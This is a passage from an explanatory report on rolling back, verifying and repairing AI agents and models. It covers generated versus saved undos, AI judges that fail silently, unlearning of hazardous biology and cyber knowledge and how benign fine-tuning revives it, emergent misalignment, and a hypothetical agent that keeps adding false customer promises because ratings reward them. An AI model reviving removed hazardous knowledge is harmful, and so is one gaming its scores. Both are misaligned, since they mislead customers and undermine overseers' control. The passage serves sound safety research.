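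Given up to four attempts and a rough description of what had gone wrong, the language model repaired 180 of the 197 changes with the larger language and none with the original. On 48 of the changes that needed the larger language, a smaller model repaired 18, compared with 47 for the main model. Many changes therefore require the larger language, but it doesn't guarantee that a given model will write a correct undo.

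With a full backup, an operator wouldn't need to write an undo at all, but restoring it also erases later good changes. In a separate test with 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues made one change, followed it with a legitimate later change, and then tried to undo only the first. They compared three methods:

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
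| Restore a full backup | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the saved values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo that a language model wrote | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

As expected, the full backup failed every time. Restoring selected values always worked when the two changes affected different parts, but only about half the time when they affected the same part, such as two additions to the same chain of processing steps. The model's undo never succeeded on a task where restoring the saved values failed. Operators should therefore save the exact old values when they can, and use a written undo only for things that can't be saved.

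To decide which values to save, the operator has to know everything a change touched, but an agent's own description may be incomplete. Sah and colleagues compared the harness before and after each change and recorded what the change did as it ran. When they deliberately left an effect out of each of 300 descriptions, this check caught every omission. But it covered only the simulated harness, and would miss effects on outside services or on programs the harness doesn't manage.

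### Programs that are still running

Restoring an agent's files doesn't stop the programs it has started. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which use Git, a version-tracking tool, to return to an earlier version of the code. Git restores the files, but a running program keeps what it had already loaded in memory. If an agent started a web server with a faulty setting, the server would keep using that setting after Git restored the correct file. Restoring only the program leaves it working with files that have changed since its state was saved.

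Products that advertise checkpoints differ in what they save. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and sorted them by what a rollback restores. One type restores the conversation, the agent's memory and its progress through a task, but not its working files or running programs. If a user of such a product restores a checkpoint from an hour ago, the agent could lose its memory of that hour while the changes it made to its files remain.

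*TenonAgent* (2026) avoids the difficulty by limiting when a restart can happen. Its controller shuts down and rebuilds an agent's working environment only between actions, and only under these conditions:

- The last action and every program it started have finished.
- The next action doesn't need a background program, an open connection or a live session from an earlier one.
- All files that must last are in named folders.
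- The conversation and the agent's progress are stored outside the environment.

If an agent breaks one of these conditions, for example by starting a server it will need later, the controller leaves the environment running. The invented company could use the same list to decide which agents are simple enough to roll back with one command.

### Saved copies compared with regenerated undos

Wang and Qi, who work at the software company Uniphore, tested how much difference a saved copy makes. They describe an agent as having four parts: its weights, its system prompt, its tool definitions and its skills. Their platform reads records of an agent's work, finds failures, drafts a change to one of these parts and asks a verifier whether the change should go live. They use three measures of how well an operator can undo a change:

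- **Re-approval (g)** is 0 if the platform kept the old version and can simply write it back. It is 1 if the platform has to generate an undo and get the verifier to approve it.
- **Restoration fidelity (ρ)** is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- **Blast radius (β)** is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live.

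Re-approval matters because the verifier that has to judge the undo is the same one that approved the faulty change.

The experiments used τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, calls software tools and edits a database. Wang and Qi used its 50 airline tasks and set aside 20 for testing. An agent passes a task if it leaves the database in the right state, though a few tasks also require it to give the customer certain information. Their starting agent passed just over half.

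Both the agent and the simulated customer behave a little differently each time, so some outcomes change even when the agent has not. To measure this noise, Wang and Qi ran the unchanged agent twice and compared the runs. Restoration fidelity was 0.95 on the 20 test tasks, and the blast radius was 0.08 on all 50 tasks. A restored agent that scores 0.95 has therefore recovered as much of its earlier behaviour as the test can detect.

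They then compared restoring the saved prompt with generating an undo. For the second method, they hid the old prompt and asked the program that writes changes to reverse its own edit. It produced three versions, which they tested on the 30 remaining tasks:

| Method | Restoration fidelity | Unchanged agent compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Saved prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Generated undo, version 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
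| Generated undo, version 2 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Generated undo, version 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Restoring the saved prompt brought back the agent's earlier behaviour, with no measurable difference in the test. The generated undos fell short by 0.16 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.27).

The result for the saved prompt is unsurprising because the restored text was identical to the original, and Wang and Qi present it mainly as a control. It doesn't conflict with Tallam's experiment, in which an agent kept most of its new decisiveness after its self-description was restored. Tallam's agent had stored memories in the meantime, and the four parts Wang and Qi describe don't include persistent memory. The evidence against generated undos is real but limited. The three versions were close rewrites of one another, and the platform's verifier refused all of them, so none would have gone live.

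To measure the effects that a rollback can't reverse, Wang and Qi deployed three approved changes one at a time and tested each on all 50 tasks. Outcomes differed on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks. Noise alone accounted for 8%, so the changes themselves altered about 17% of outcomes on average. Wang and Qi had to leave out a fourth change because its test data were lost.

Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average success rate hardly changed. An operator who watched only that average would probably have concluded that the edits did nothing, although about one customer in six would have got a different result. The company could compensate customers who got a worse result, for example with a refund.

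### The verifier and the two-condition rule

A saved copy makes it easier to remove a bad change, but it's the verifier that has to stop one from going live. Wang and Qi measure a verifier's strength, σ, by how well it agrees with a trusted reference. They use the Matthews correlation, a standard statistic that runs from −1 to 1:

σ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

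TP and TN count the cases that the verifier correctly passes and correctly fails. FP counts those it wrongly passes, and FN those it wrongly fails. In one test, an AI judge assessed 80 attempts at airline tasks, of which 38 were successful and 42 were not. It passed 30 of the successful attempts and wrongly passed 4 of the others, which gives

σ = (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) / √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) ≈ 0.70

Wang and Qi prefer this score to plain accuracy because it gives 0 to a verifier that approves everything. If 90% of proposed changes were good, that verifier would be 90% accurate and look reliable. The judge's score of 0.70 is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.00, because its mistakes came from only a few tasks.

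An AI judge on Wang and Qi's own platform did much worse. It scored sets of training examples before the platform used them to update a model's weights. Its instructions were to reward variety and to mark down any set dominated by a few kinds of task. The version the company was using gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the examples were. It gave the same score after Wang and Qi deleted every mention of imbalance from its instructions and input.

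They then tested 37 configurations of the judge, and in nine of them the score stayed the same at every level of imbalance. The company had assumed the judge was working because it never reported an error. All nine configurations used the smallest of the three models tested, while the two larger models responded to imbalance when given the same inputs. More precise instructions also helped. When the prompt said to score a set at most 0.10 if more than half its examples came from one task, the small model complied in all 30 runs, compared with none under the original wording.

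Wang and Qi recommend a low-effort test for this kind of failure, which is to remove the property the judge is supposed to assess and see whether its score changes. They also recommend repeating the test whenever the judge's model, prompt or request format changes, because the same judge worked in some configurations and not in others.

From these results they derive a rule with two conditions. A change may go live without human approval only if

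1. the platform has kept the old version, so that g = 0, and
2. someone has measured the verifier's strength, and σ is at or above a set minimum.

If either quantity is unknown, the platform holds the change and records what is missing, so that a person can see why. Wang and Qi argue that neither condition can make up for the other. Even a strong verifier makes some mistakes, and these are permanent without the old version. With a weak verifier, the platform can easily remove bad changes but will keep installing more of them.

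One platform lets edits to prompts, tools and skills go live without human approval, but reversibility alone isn't enough for weight updates. The platform keeps the previous adapter, yet a human must still approve each update because the AI judge that verifies it can fail silently.

The evidence for the rule is uneven. To test whether weaker verifiers choose worse changes, Wang and Qi randomly flipped some of the reference's verdicts. The chosen changes got worse, by up to 0.067 in the share of tasks passed, but chance could explain the trend, and they estimate that a firm answer would take about 220 test tasks instead of 20. They also couldn't settle on a minimum for σ, because the point at which a weaker verifier began to do harm moved between 0.41 and 0.56 depending on how many runs they averaged.

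The rule comes from one company's platform, and its designers applied it after the fact. Prompt edits were the only changes they tested from start to finish, and they used a benchmark rather than real customers. They drew their verdicts on tools, skills and weights from the definitions and didn't test them separately. The rule also doesn't limit how far a change's effects can spread, so a change that affects every customer could satisfy both conditions.

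### A restore drill

An operator can find many of these gaps by rehearsing a rollback on a test copy of an agent. The basic procedure is to save the agent, change it, restore it and compare it with the unchanged agent. At the invented company, a drill could go like this:

1. Run the unchanged agent twice on the same set of test conversations, and count how often the two runs have the same outcome.
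2. Save the instructions, notes, settings, tools and model version. List the running programs, the scheduled tasks and the other agents that receive messages from this one.
3. Make a typical change through the usual automated route, and let the agent hold enough conversations to write new notes and summaries. Mention a made-up code in one of them.
4. Make an unrelated improvement, such as correcting a telephone number in the notes.
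5. Ask the engineer on call to undo the first change, using only the access they normally have, and time how long it takes.
6. Compare the restored files and settings with the saved ones. Check that the corrected telephone number is still there, that the code has gone from every note and summary, and that no program or scheduled task remains from the changed version.
7. Run the restored agent on the test conversations, and compare the outcomes with those of the first run in step 1.

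The order of the last two steps matters because an agent can write new notes as soon as it starts working. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, follows the same order. It checks tool outputs, database values and digital fingerprints of the restored state, and lets the model act only if they match. It also distinguishes restoring a saved state from replaying what an agent did after an earlier restoration, since a replay can turn out differently if, for example, a command depends on the network.

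Suppose the company uses 100 test conversations, and the unchanged agent's two runs agree on 94. If the restored agent agrees with the first run on 93, the drill gives no evidence that its behaviour has changed. If it agrees on only 80, something is still different, even if every file matches. The agent's notes would be a sensible place to look first.

Before it sees the results, the company should decide how large a gap it will tolerate, and it should use enough conversations to detect a gap of that size. Wang and Qi allowed a difference of 0.05, or one task in 20, when they tested the saved prompt. They found 20 tasks too noisy for measuring the blast radius and moved to 50. Adding tasks helped, but running each task more often did not.

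A crash can also distort the comparison. In Wang and Qi's experiments, the benchmark software recorded a failed run as an empty conversation with no score and reported no error, so they had to check for missing runs themselves. *SecondChance* counts a restored session as not recovered if the serving software rejects it before the model can act. That rule is sensible for a drill too, because a real rollback would have failed at that point.

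If the rollback depends on an undo that an agent wrote, testing it from one starting condition isn't enough. Sah and colleagues accepted 179 undos that had passed in two conditions, and 30 of them then failed a test with 100 conditions. When they required success in 20 varied conditions, none of the 105 undos they accepted failed, but they also rejected 47 that would have passed. The stricter test seems better for changes that nobody will review, because a wrongly rejected undo takes some of a person's time, while a wrongly accepted one may fail when the operator needs it.

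A drill result applies only to the system as it was when the drill was run. A new model version, another place to store notes or an update to the gateway can break a rollback that used to work, so the company should repeat the drill after any such change.

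## Removing a behaviour by further training instead of restoring a copy

A restore drill assumes that there is a good earlier version to go back to. There may be none, for any of these reasons:

- Nobody kept a copy.
- The fault is older than every copy. A company that builds on another developer's model has no version from before that developer's training, so anything harmful the model learned then is in every checkpoint the company holds.
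- Later changes that the company wants to keep depend on the faulty one.

The last situation is probably the most common on a platform that changes its agents often. Suppose the invented company trains its support model in March on transcripts in which staff promised refunds too freely, then trains the same model on new booking software in April and on Portuguese in May. Restoring February's checkpoint would remove the habit of promising refunds, but also everything the model learned in April and May. The engineer can't subtract March's training from May's weights either, because all three rounds changed the same weights.

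If the company still has its training data, it can return to February's checkpoint and repeat April and May without March's transcripts. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) describes a systematic version of this for models that learn from another model's outputs. The system divides the training into chunks and saves the model between them. To remove the influence of some data, it restores the copy saved just before the first chunk that could have used the data, then retrains from there. With ten equal chunks, it repeats only two if that chunk is the ninth, but all ten if it is the first.

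Retraining a large language model from an early stage is usually too expensive. The alternative is to train the faulty model further until the unwanted knowledge or behaviour disappears. Further training may restore only part of the earlier behaviour, like the generated undos that Wang and Qi tested.

### How unlearning works

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss on a piece of text measures how badly it predicted the words. For a single word, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that word. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 if it gave it 0.001. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while unlearning adjusts them to raise the loss on selected text.

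The developer first collects a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. A common method then adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget and L_retain are the model's average losses on the two sets. The minus sign means the total falls as the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. The second term penalises damage to everything else, and α sets how much that damage counts. Without the second term, the model could lower the total by becoming useless at everything. The developer stops training when the model fails questions about the forget set and still passes tests of its other abilities.

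Other methods change the first term. Some train the model on random or incorrect answers. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever the model reads text from the forget set.

The formula measures only the model's outputs, not the information stored in its weights. Training can therefore succeed by preventing the stored information from reaching the output. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change near a model's final layers can sharply reduce accuracy while its deeper internal representations stay almost the same.

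*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration that further training can leave traces of a behaviour in a model even when its outputs no longer show it. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost identical and no test of ordinary behaviour would have told them apart. But when both were then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only one.

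### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines information as removed when the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero, so nobody could work out the answer from the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer trained a model on that history and then made it unlearn the date. If the unlearning was complete, the weights should be the same as if the model had been trained on the real history and then made to unlearn the date, apart from chance variation in training.

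Nobody can measure directly whether further training has removed a model's knowledge or only suppressed it, so researchers train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. It is hard to tell whether the model is recovering old knowledge or learning it afresh. If researchers retrain it on the same facts it was supposed to forget, a good score afterwards is little evidence that it had retained them.

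Deeb and Roger solved this by using facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model could then answer the questions it had not seen again, the answers must still have been in its weights. They reported a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

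If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one 54%, the recovery rate is 0.9. For facts the models learned in their original training, the rate was at least 0.88 with all three unlearning methods, counting only runs that preserved the models' other abilities. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, since a model can guess some multiple-choice answers, but guessing can't easily explain scores close to the original's.

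The results were different for facts the researchers had added themselves in later training. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 0.35, so the model's accuracy after retraining was below 35%. A model never trained on the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so little recoverable knowledge seems to have remained. This suggests that a company may find it easier to remove something it recently trained into a model than something the model learned in its initial training. However, Deeb and Roger used only one such dataset, and they warn that tests on recently added facts can make an unlearning method look more reliable than it is.

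Unlearned knowledge can also come back by accident. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, studied "benign relearning", in which training on harmless data restores knowledge the data don't contain. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn text from the Harry Potter books and then trained it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning but named Hermione again after retraining. In tests of this kind, retraining recovered the missing names or titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after deeper unlearning.

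A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" repeatedly appeared together, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, although "Mark" was not in the new data. Unlearning had made both names less likely, but had not broken the link between them. The stronger the link had been, the more often the pair came back. After 17 training steps, the model produced the pair in every test if it had occurred seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once.

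Further training can also restore dangerous knowledge that a model was trained to forget. On questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks, an AI judge gave one unlearned model's answers an average of 1.27 out of 10. After further training on general public information that contained none of the answers, the average rose to 6.2. But the result depended on the form of the test. With RMU, an unlearning method, Hu and colleagues could easily revive multiple-choice answers but could not get the model to complete sentences with the forgotten knowledge. A developer who tried only one kind of question could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much knowledge had returned.

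### Reversibility and collateral damage

Xu and colleagues classify the results of unlearning by whether a short period of retraining brings the forgotten material back and whether unlearning also damaged what the model was supposed to keep. A developer removing a dangerous ability wants unlearning that retraining can't reverse and that leaves everything else intact.

Their main test used a model with 6 billion parameters, and they varied the method, the number of successive unlearning requests and the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. After a single request, the model usually kept most of its other abilities, but retraining often restored its accuracy on the forgotten material to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. Longer series of requests gave more varied results. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the original model, then after unlearning, then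 after retraining:

| Unlearning run | Forgotten material | Retained material |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, low learning rate | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 100 requests, learning rate six times higher | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |
| 50 requests, changing only selected weights | 78.9% → 27.8% → 31.5% | 65.5% → 51.4% → 53.5% |

The first two models looked equally broken after unlearning, but retraining restored the first completely and the second hardly at all. Both were retrained on the forget set itself, so the first model may have relearned some of the forgotten material. That can't easily explain why its accuracy on the retained material also returned, since the retraining didn't include that material. Most of what the model knew must have survived while it was failing almost every question.

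The last run comes closest to what a developer would want. Xu and colleagues call it seemingly irreversible, a qualification that matters because they retrained this model only on unrelated text. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance. The model from the last run also lost 14 percentage points on the material it was supposed to keep, which many companies would not accept.

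They also found a way to predict whether a model will recover. They measured how far each layer's internal activity had moved from the original and averaged the distances. On the forgotten material, the average before any retraining was about 12 for the first model in the table and about 133 for the second. A developer could use this measure to spot shallow unlearning that an accuracy score would miss. But it predicts recovery only for a fixed amount and type of retraining, so a large distance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

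### Which later training brings it back

A company that continues to train a model after unlearning needs to know which data could bring back what was removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that data on the same topic revived only a little more than unrelated data when the model was trained for the same number of steps on each dataset and the highest recovery during training was compared. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had shown a larger difference, but its comparison was unfair because its datasets differed in size, so the model received more training on some than on others. In the Harry Potter test, even meaningless Latin filler text revived about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

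They propose that sentence structure matters more. To test this, they used a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They made a model forget the full names of certain authors, which it had learned from questions such as "What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City?" They then retrained it either on different questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, or on questions that asked for other authors' full names in the same wording as before. After 50 steps of unlearning with one method, retraining on the questions with the same wording brought the forgotten names back within a small number of steps, while retraining on the questions about the same authors restored none of them, however long it lasted.

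Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating the fixed phrases in an answer, such as "The full name of the author is", from the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss much more on the fixed phrases than on the name, because the phrases occurred in many answers. The model had mostly forgotten how to begin the sentence, so any training that restored the beginning also restored access to the name.

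Hu and colleagues' experiment with lists of names fits this explanation. Lists of women's names revived the forgotten pair of men's names in 20% of tests, compared with 9% for gibberish. The women's names had the same form as the forgotten lists, but they were also closer in topic, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Filtering later training data by topic therefore wouldn't be enough for the invented company. If the company made its support model unlearn one customer's address, training on thousands of ordinary exchanges about other customers' addresses could bring that address back. Nobody has tested that case, but the data would have the same structure as the data that revived the authors' names.

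Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more general theory of why trained behaviour reverses. They start from the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer, and derive how one small training step changes it. In a simplified case, the change is proportional to

a(1 − a) × [−a ΣG² + (1 − a) ΣB² + Σ(G − B)D]

Here a is the probability of an acceptable answer. G is the probability of each possible next word when the answer will be acceptable, B is the corresponding probability when the answer will be unacceptable, and D is how often each word occurs in the training data. The sums run over all the words.

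The first two terms in the brackets form what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force, which pulls the model back from whichever state it is in. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, and its unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten possible next words, so that ΣB² is 0.1. If all its acceptable answers use the same next word, ΣG² is 1 and the rebound is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If the acceptable answers are also spread evenly over ten words, the rebound is −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08, about eleven times weaker. The theory therefore predicts that a behaviour learned from repetitive examples will be less stable. In their experiments, models trained to refuse harmful requests with a fixed template lost this behaviour faster than models trained on varied refusals.

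The last term, the driving force, is the pull of the new training data. It is stronger when the model already distinguishes clearly between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A model can retain this distinction from earlier training after the behaviour itself has disappeared, so it should learn the behaviour faster the second time. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until their scores were close to where they had started, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the first round lasted, the faster the models changed in the third. This happened with safe answers, broadly harmful answers, and positive or negative film reviews.

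The theory applies to limited amounts of one kind of training, and Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in a large model. They suggest that the theory may also explain relearning after unlearning, but their experiments didn't include unlearned models. They did show that two models with the same score can respond very differently to the same later training because of what each had learned before.

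### When removal has held up

Some methods resist relearning much better. In response to their English and Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn Korean, then replaced it with a second model trained to imitate its outputs, a method called distillation. The second model started from random weights, so it had no hidden knowledge of Korean, and it gained almost none from the first model's outputs. It then took much longer to learn Korean than a model that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as long as a model trained on data with all the Korean text filtered out.

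Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise. They damaged the unlearned model's weights and then repaired the model by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

θ stands for the model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the old model the damage removes. If α is 0, nothing changes. As α gets closer to 1, less of the original remains, so the model resists relearning better but costs more to repair. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the training data as unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

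These results come from very small models and tasks where wanted and unwanted material are easy to separate, such as English and Korean. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from a model with 2 billion parameters. The method again slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and other methods had a similar trade-off between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data and expect a large developer to do better, which is plausible, but they haven't shown it.

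The finding about sentence structure suggests a remedy that takes less computation. Yoon and colleagues had another model paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning began, so that the fixed phrases no longer dominated. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining on the original wording no longer revived any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget. The main test used facts about invented authors that the model had learned in a later round of training. Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove, so the test is weaker evidence about knowledge from the model's original training.

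Each of these experiments shows that a model resisted a certain amount of retraining on certain data, not that the removal is permanent. Even a model that never had an ability can acquire it from suitable data, so the most a developer can hope for is a model that relearns the ability no more easily than such a model would learn it. Lee and colleagues came near that standard in their smallest models. A test that fails to recover an ability can also mislead. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make retraining harder, and it appeared to work until they tried a wider range of training settings.

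### Repairing a model that misbehaves broadly

Developers may also want to use further training to correct a model's general conduct. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. For example, models trained to write insecure code have given harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code.

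*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this fault can be easy to correct. After training on insecure code had made a model misaligned, the researchers suppressed the misbehaviour by training the model on a small number of correct answers, whether about code or another subject. Huang and colleagues also found that a few steps of training on harmless answers sharply reduced the rate of misaligned responses. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two further papers that found ways to realign a model quickly. An operator without a good checkpoint therefore has a reasonable chance of repairing such a model.

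However, some of the apparent speed may come from how researchers built their data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a model almost at once, but the lengths of the responses in the training data explained most of the effect. After the researchers equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The repair still worked, but it didn't protect the models against the next round of bad data. Huang and colleagues similarly found that a few steps of harmful training brought the misbehaviour back in models that harmless training had repaired.

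The success with emergent misalignment also does not extend to every kind of misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* states this explicitly and gives a counterexample. An internal version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users without prompting, and further training on harmless text written by people made this worse. Corrective training also changes the weights and can have its own side effects, so an operator should save a checkpoint before starting it, even if the model is already faulty, and test the repaired model for much more than the original problem.

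### Why a fault can return after an exact rollback

Restoring a checkpoint from before the fault avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the restored weights contain nothing from the faulty training. But the cause of the fault is often outside the weights. If the same data, reward or stored notes are still in place when the system starts changing again, they can produce the same fault.

The evidence is strongest for training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained models on insecure code and examined them at different points. At step 8 they had already learned the coding task and were still well behaved, but after 40 steps they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. If an operator discovered the fault at step 40, restored the checkpoint from step 8 and continued training on the same data, the model would probably be misaligned again by step 40. This is an inference,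 because the paper didn't test a rollback followed by more training. Its results do suggest that the operator could fix the fault by simply restoring the earlier checkpoint and stopping there. Where misalignment appeared before the model had fully learned the task, stopping at 75 to 87% of the way still gave a well-behaved model.

Stored memories can also outlast a rollback, as Tallam's experiment showed. In that experiment, the fault never fully went away. An agent could also behave well right after a rollback and relapse later, when a task leads it to read an old note.

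The argument about rewards rests on reasoning alone. Suppose the nightly program at the invented company added the false promise of free cancellation because customers who had to pay a fee gave the agent poor ratings, which the scoring program counts. The engineer restores the old instructions at noon. That night the program reads similar complaints, and the scoring program still gives a higher score to an agent that promises free cancellation. If the program has a 20% chance of adding the promise again each night, the promise has an 89% chance of returning within ten nights (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

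The faulty version may also have added to the causes. Its conversations go into the logs that the nightly program reads, and a later training run may use them as examples, which can pass the faulty version's traits on to the restored system.

An exact rollback still has an advantage over corrective training when the fault might return. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a model will relearn a behaviour faster after further training has removed it than it learned it the first time. A checkpoint from before the fault should learn it no faster than before, giving the operator about as long to notice the problem as the first time, although nobody has compared the two methods directly.

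The operator should therefore find and fix the cause of the fault before letting the automated process run again. At the invented company, the engineer could remove the misleading conversations from the nightly program's input and stop the scoring program from rewarding promises the company can't keep. The engineer should also add a question about cancellation deadlines to the test conversations, so that an edit with the same mistake fails before it goes live. If nobody can identify the cause, the safest course is to keep automatic changes to that agent switched off after the rollback.

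## What the changed system does before it is restored

Finding the cause of a fault can stop it from returning, but it does not undo what the system did while the fault was active. An agent can send messages, move money and alter shared records in the hours before an engineer restores it. Restoring a checkpoint or a saved prompt does not reverse any of these actions.

Suppose the faulty edit at the invented company did more than mislead forty customers about cancellation. One of them cancelled her hotel because of the agent's promise, and the hotel charged her a £120 fee. The agent also wrote the wrong deadline into a help page that staff edit too, and it had 500 conversations that the company keeps for training later versions of its model. The company can probably reimburse the fee, and it can correct the help page if it takes care to preserve what staff have added since. The conversations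 may have the longest-lasting effects, even though they look harmless.

### Undoing an action and compensating for it

Database engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A database can normally undo a transaction (a group of changes that must either all take effect or all fail) because it hides the changes from everyone else until the transaction is complete. But other transactions may have to wait for the data, and Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) pointed out in *Sagas* that a long transaction can significantly delay shorter and more common ones. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. If the sequence can't be completed, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that have already taken effect.

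For example, a travel agent's software might charge a customer's card (T₁), reserve a room (T₂) and book a flight (T₃). If the flight turns out to be full, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

C₂ releases the room and C₁ refunds the card. Unlike an ordinary database rollback, this doesn't hide what happened in between. The customer's money was gone for a while, and another traveller may have chosen a different hotel because this one looked full.

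*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes compensation as undoing a transaction's effects "in a semantic manner" instead of physically restoring an earlier state. The resulting state has to be consistent, but it may differ from the one the database would have reached without the transaction. The advantage is that other people's transactions stay intact, even if they relied on the undone one.

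Refunding a fee may not undo all its effects. Suppose the customer who cancelled her hotel had £100 in her account. The £120 fee leaves her £20 overdrawn, and her bank charges her £25 for that. When the company refunds £120, her balance rises to only £75. To leave her no worse off, the company has to pay her £145 in total, and it will learn about the extra £25 only if she mentions it. Even then, her bank statement looks different from before. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting business software, notes that reversing a bank transfer likewise leaves two transfers on record.

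Some actions have no obvious counterpart. The same site gives the example of a letter already in the mailbox, which will be delivered whatever the sender does, though the sender can phone the recipient and ask them to ignore it. The invented company can likewise write to the forty customers with the correct deadline, but the correction comes too late for anyone who has already missed it.

Compensation can also go wrong. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, lists several ways, including these:

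- The compensating step fails, for example because the customer's card has expired. The software tries again, and eventually a person has to take over.
- A step that seemed to have failed succeeds late. The software gives up on a slow charge and refunds it, and then the charge goes through.
- An irreversible step comes too early. If the software emails a confirmation before it has reserved the room, it can't take the email back when the reservation fails.

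Designers can avoid the last problem by making the email the final step. This is harder with an AI agent, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. According to Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, compensation depends on the application and is hard to generalise. Someone therefore has to work out a compensating step for each kind of action an agent might take, preferably before the agent acts.

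Microsoft also warns that the software must not lose the information it needs to compensate. Rolling back an agent can delete that information. If the agent's notes contain the only list of customers who received the false promise, restoring yesterday's notes erases the list. The engineer should therefore copy the current notes and logs to a safe place before restoring anything.

### Paying twice after a rollback

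Restoring an agent can also cause new harm. Suppose a company saves a support agent's state at 10:00, when its task list shows that a customer is owed £80. At 10:05 the agent pays the refund and marks the task as done. At 10:20 an engineer restores the 10:00 copy because of an unrelated fault. The task list shows the refund as unpaid again, so the agent pays another £80. The customer is paid twice because the restoration correctly returned the agent to its state before the first payment.

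Ordinary software has the same problem. DZone, a site for software developers, gives the example of a billing program that can't simply start over after a failure, because it would charge the customer for every month since the account was opened.

The usual remedy is to make an action idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Microsoft recommends this for compensating steps, so that software can safely repeat them. For a refund, the company could attach a reference based on the order number and have the payment service reject any second payment with the same reference. The agent shouldn't generate the reference, because a restored agent might generate a different one.

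This remedy is less reliable for a language model than for an ordinary program, which sends the same request each time. After a rollback, the agent might offer the customer an £80 voucher instead of a card refund, and the payment service would not detect a duplicate. A safer method is to keep a record of the agent's outside actions that rollbacks do not alter, and to check it before the restored agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence, which records irreversible effects and uses the record to limit what an agent may retry after a restoration.

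### Rating actions by how well someone can undo them

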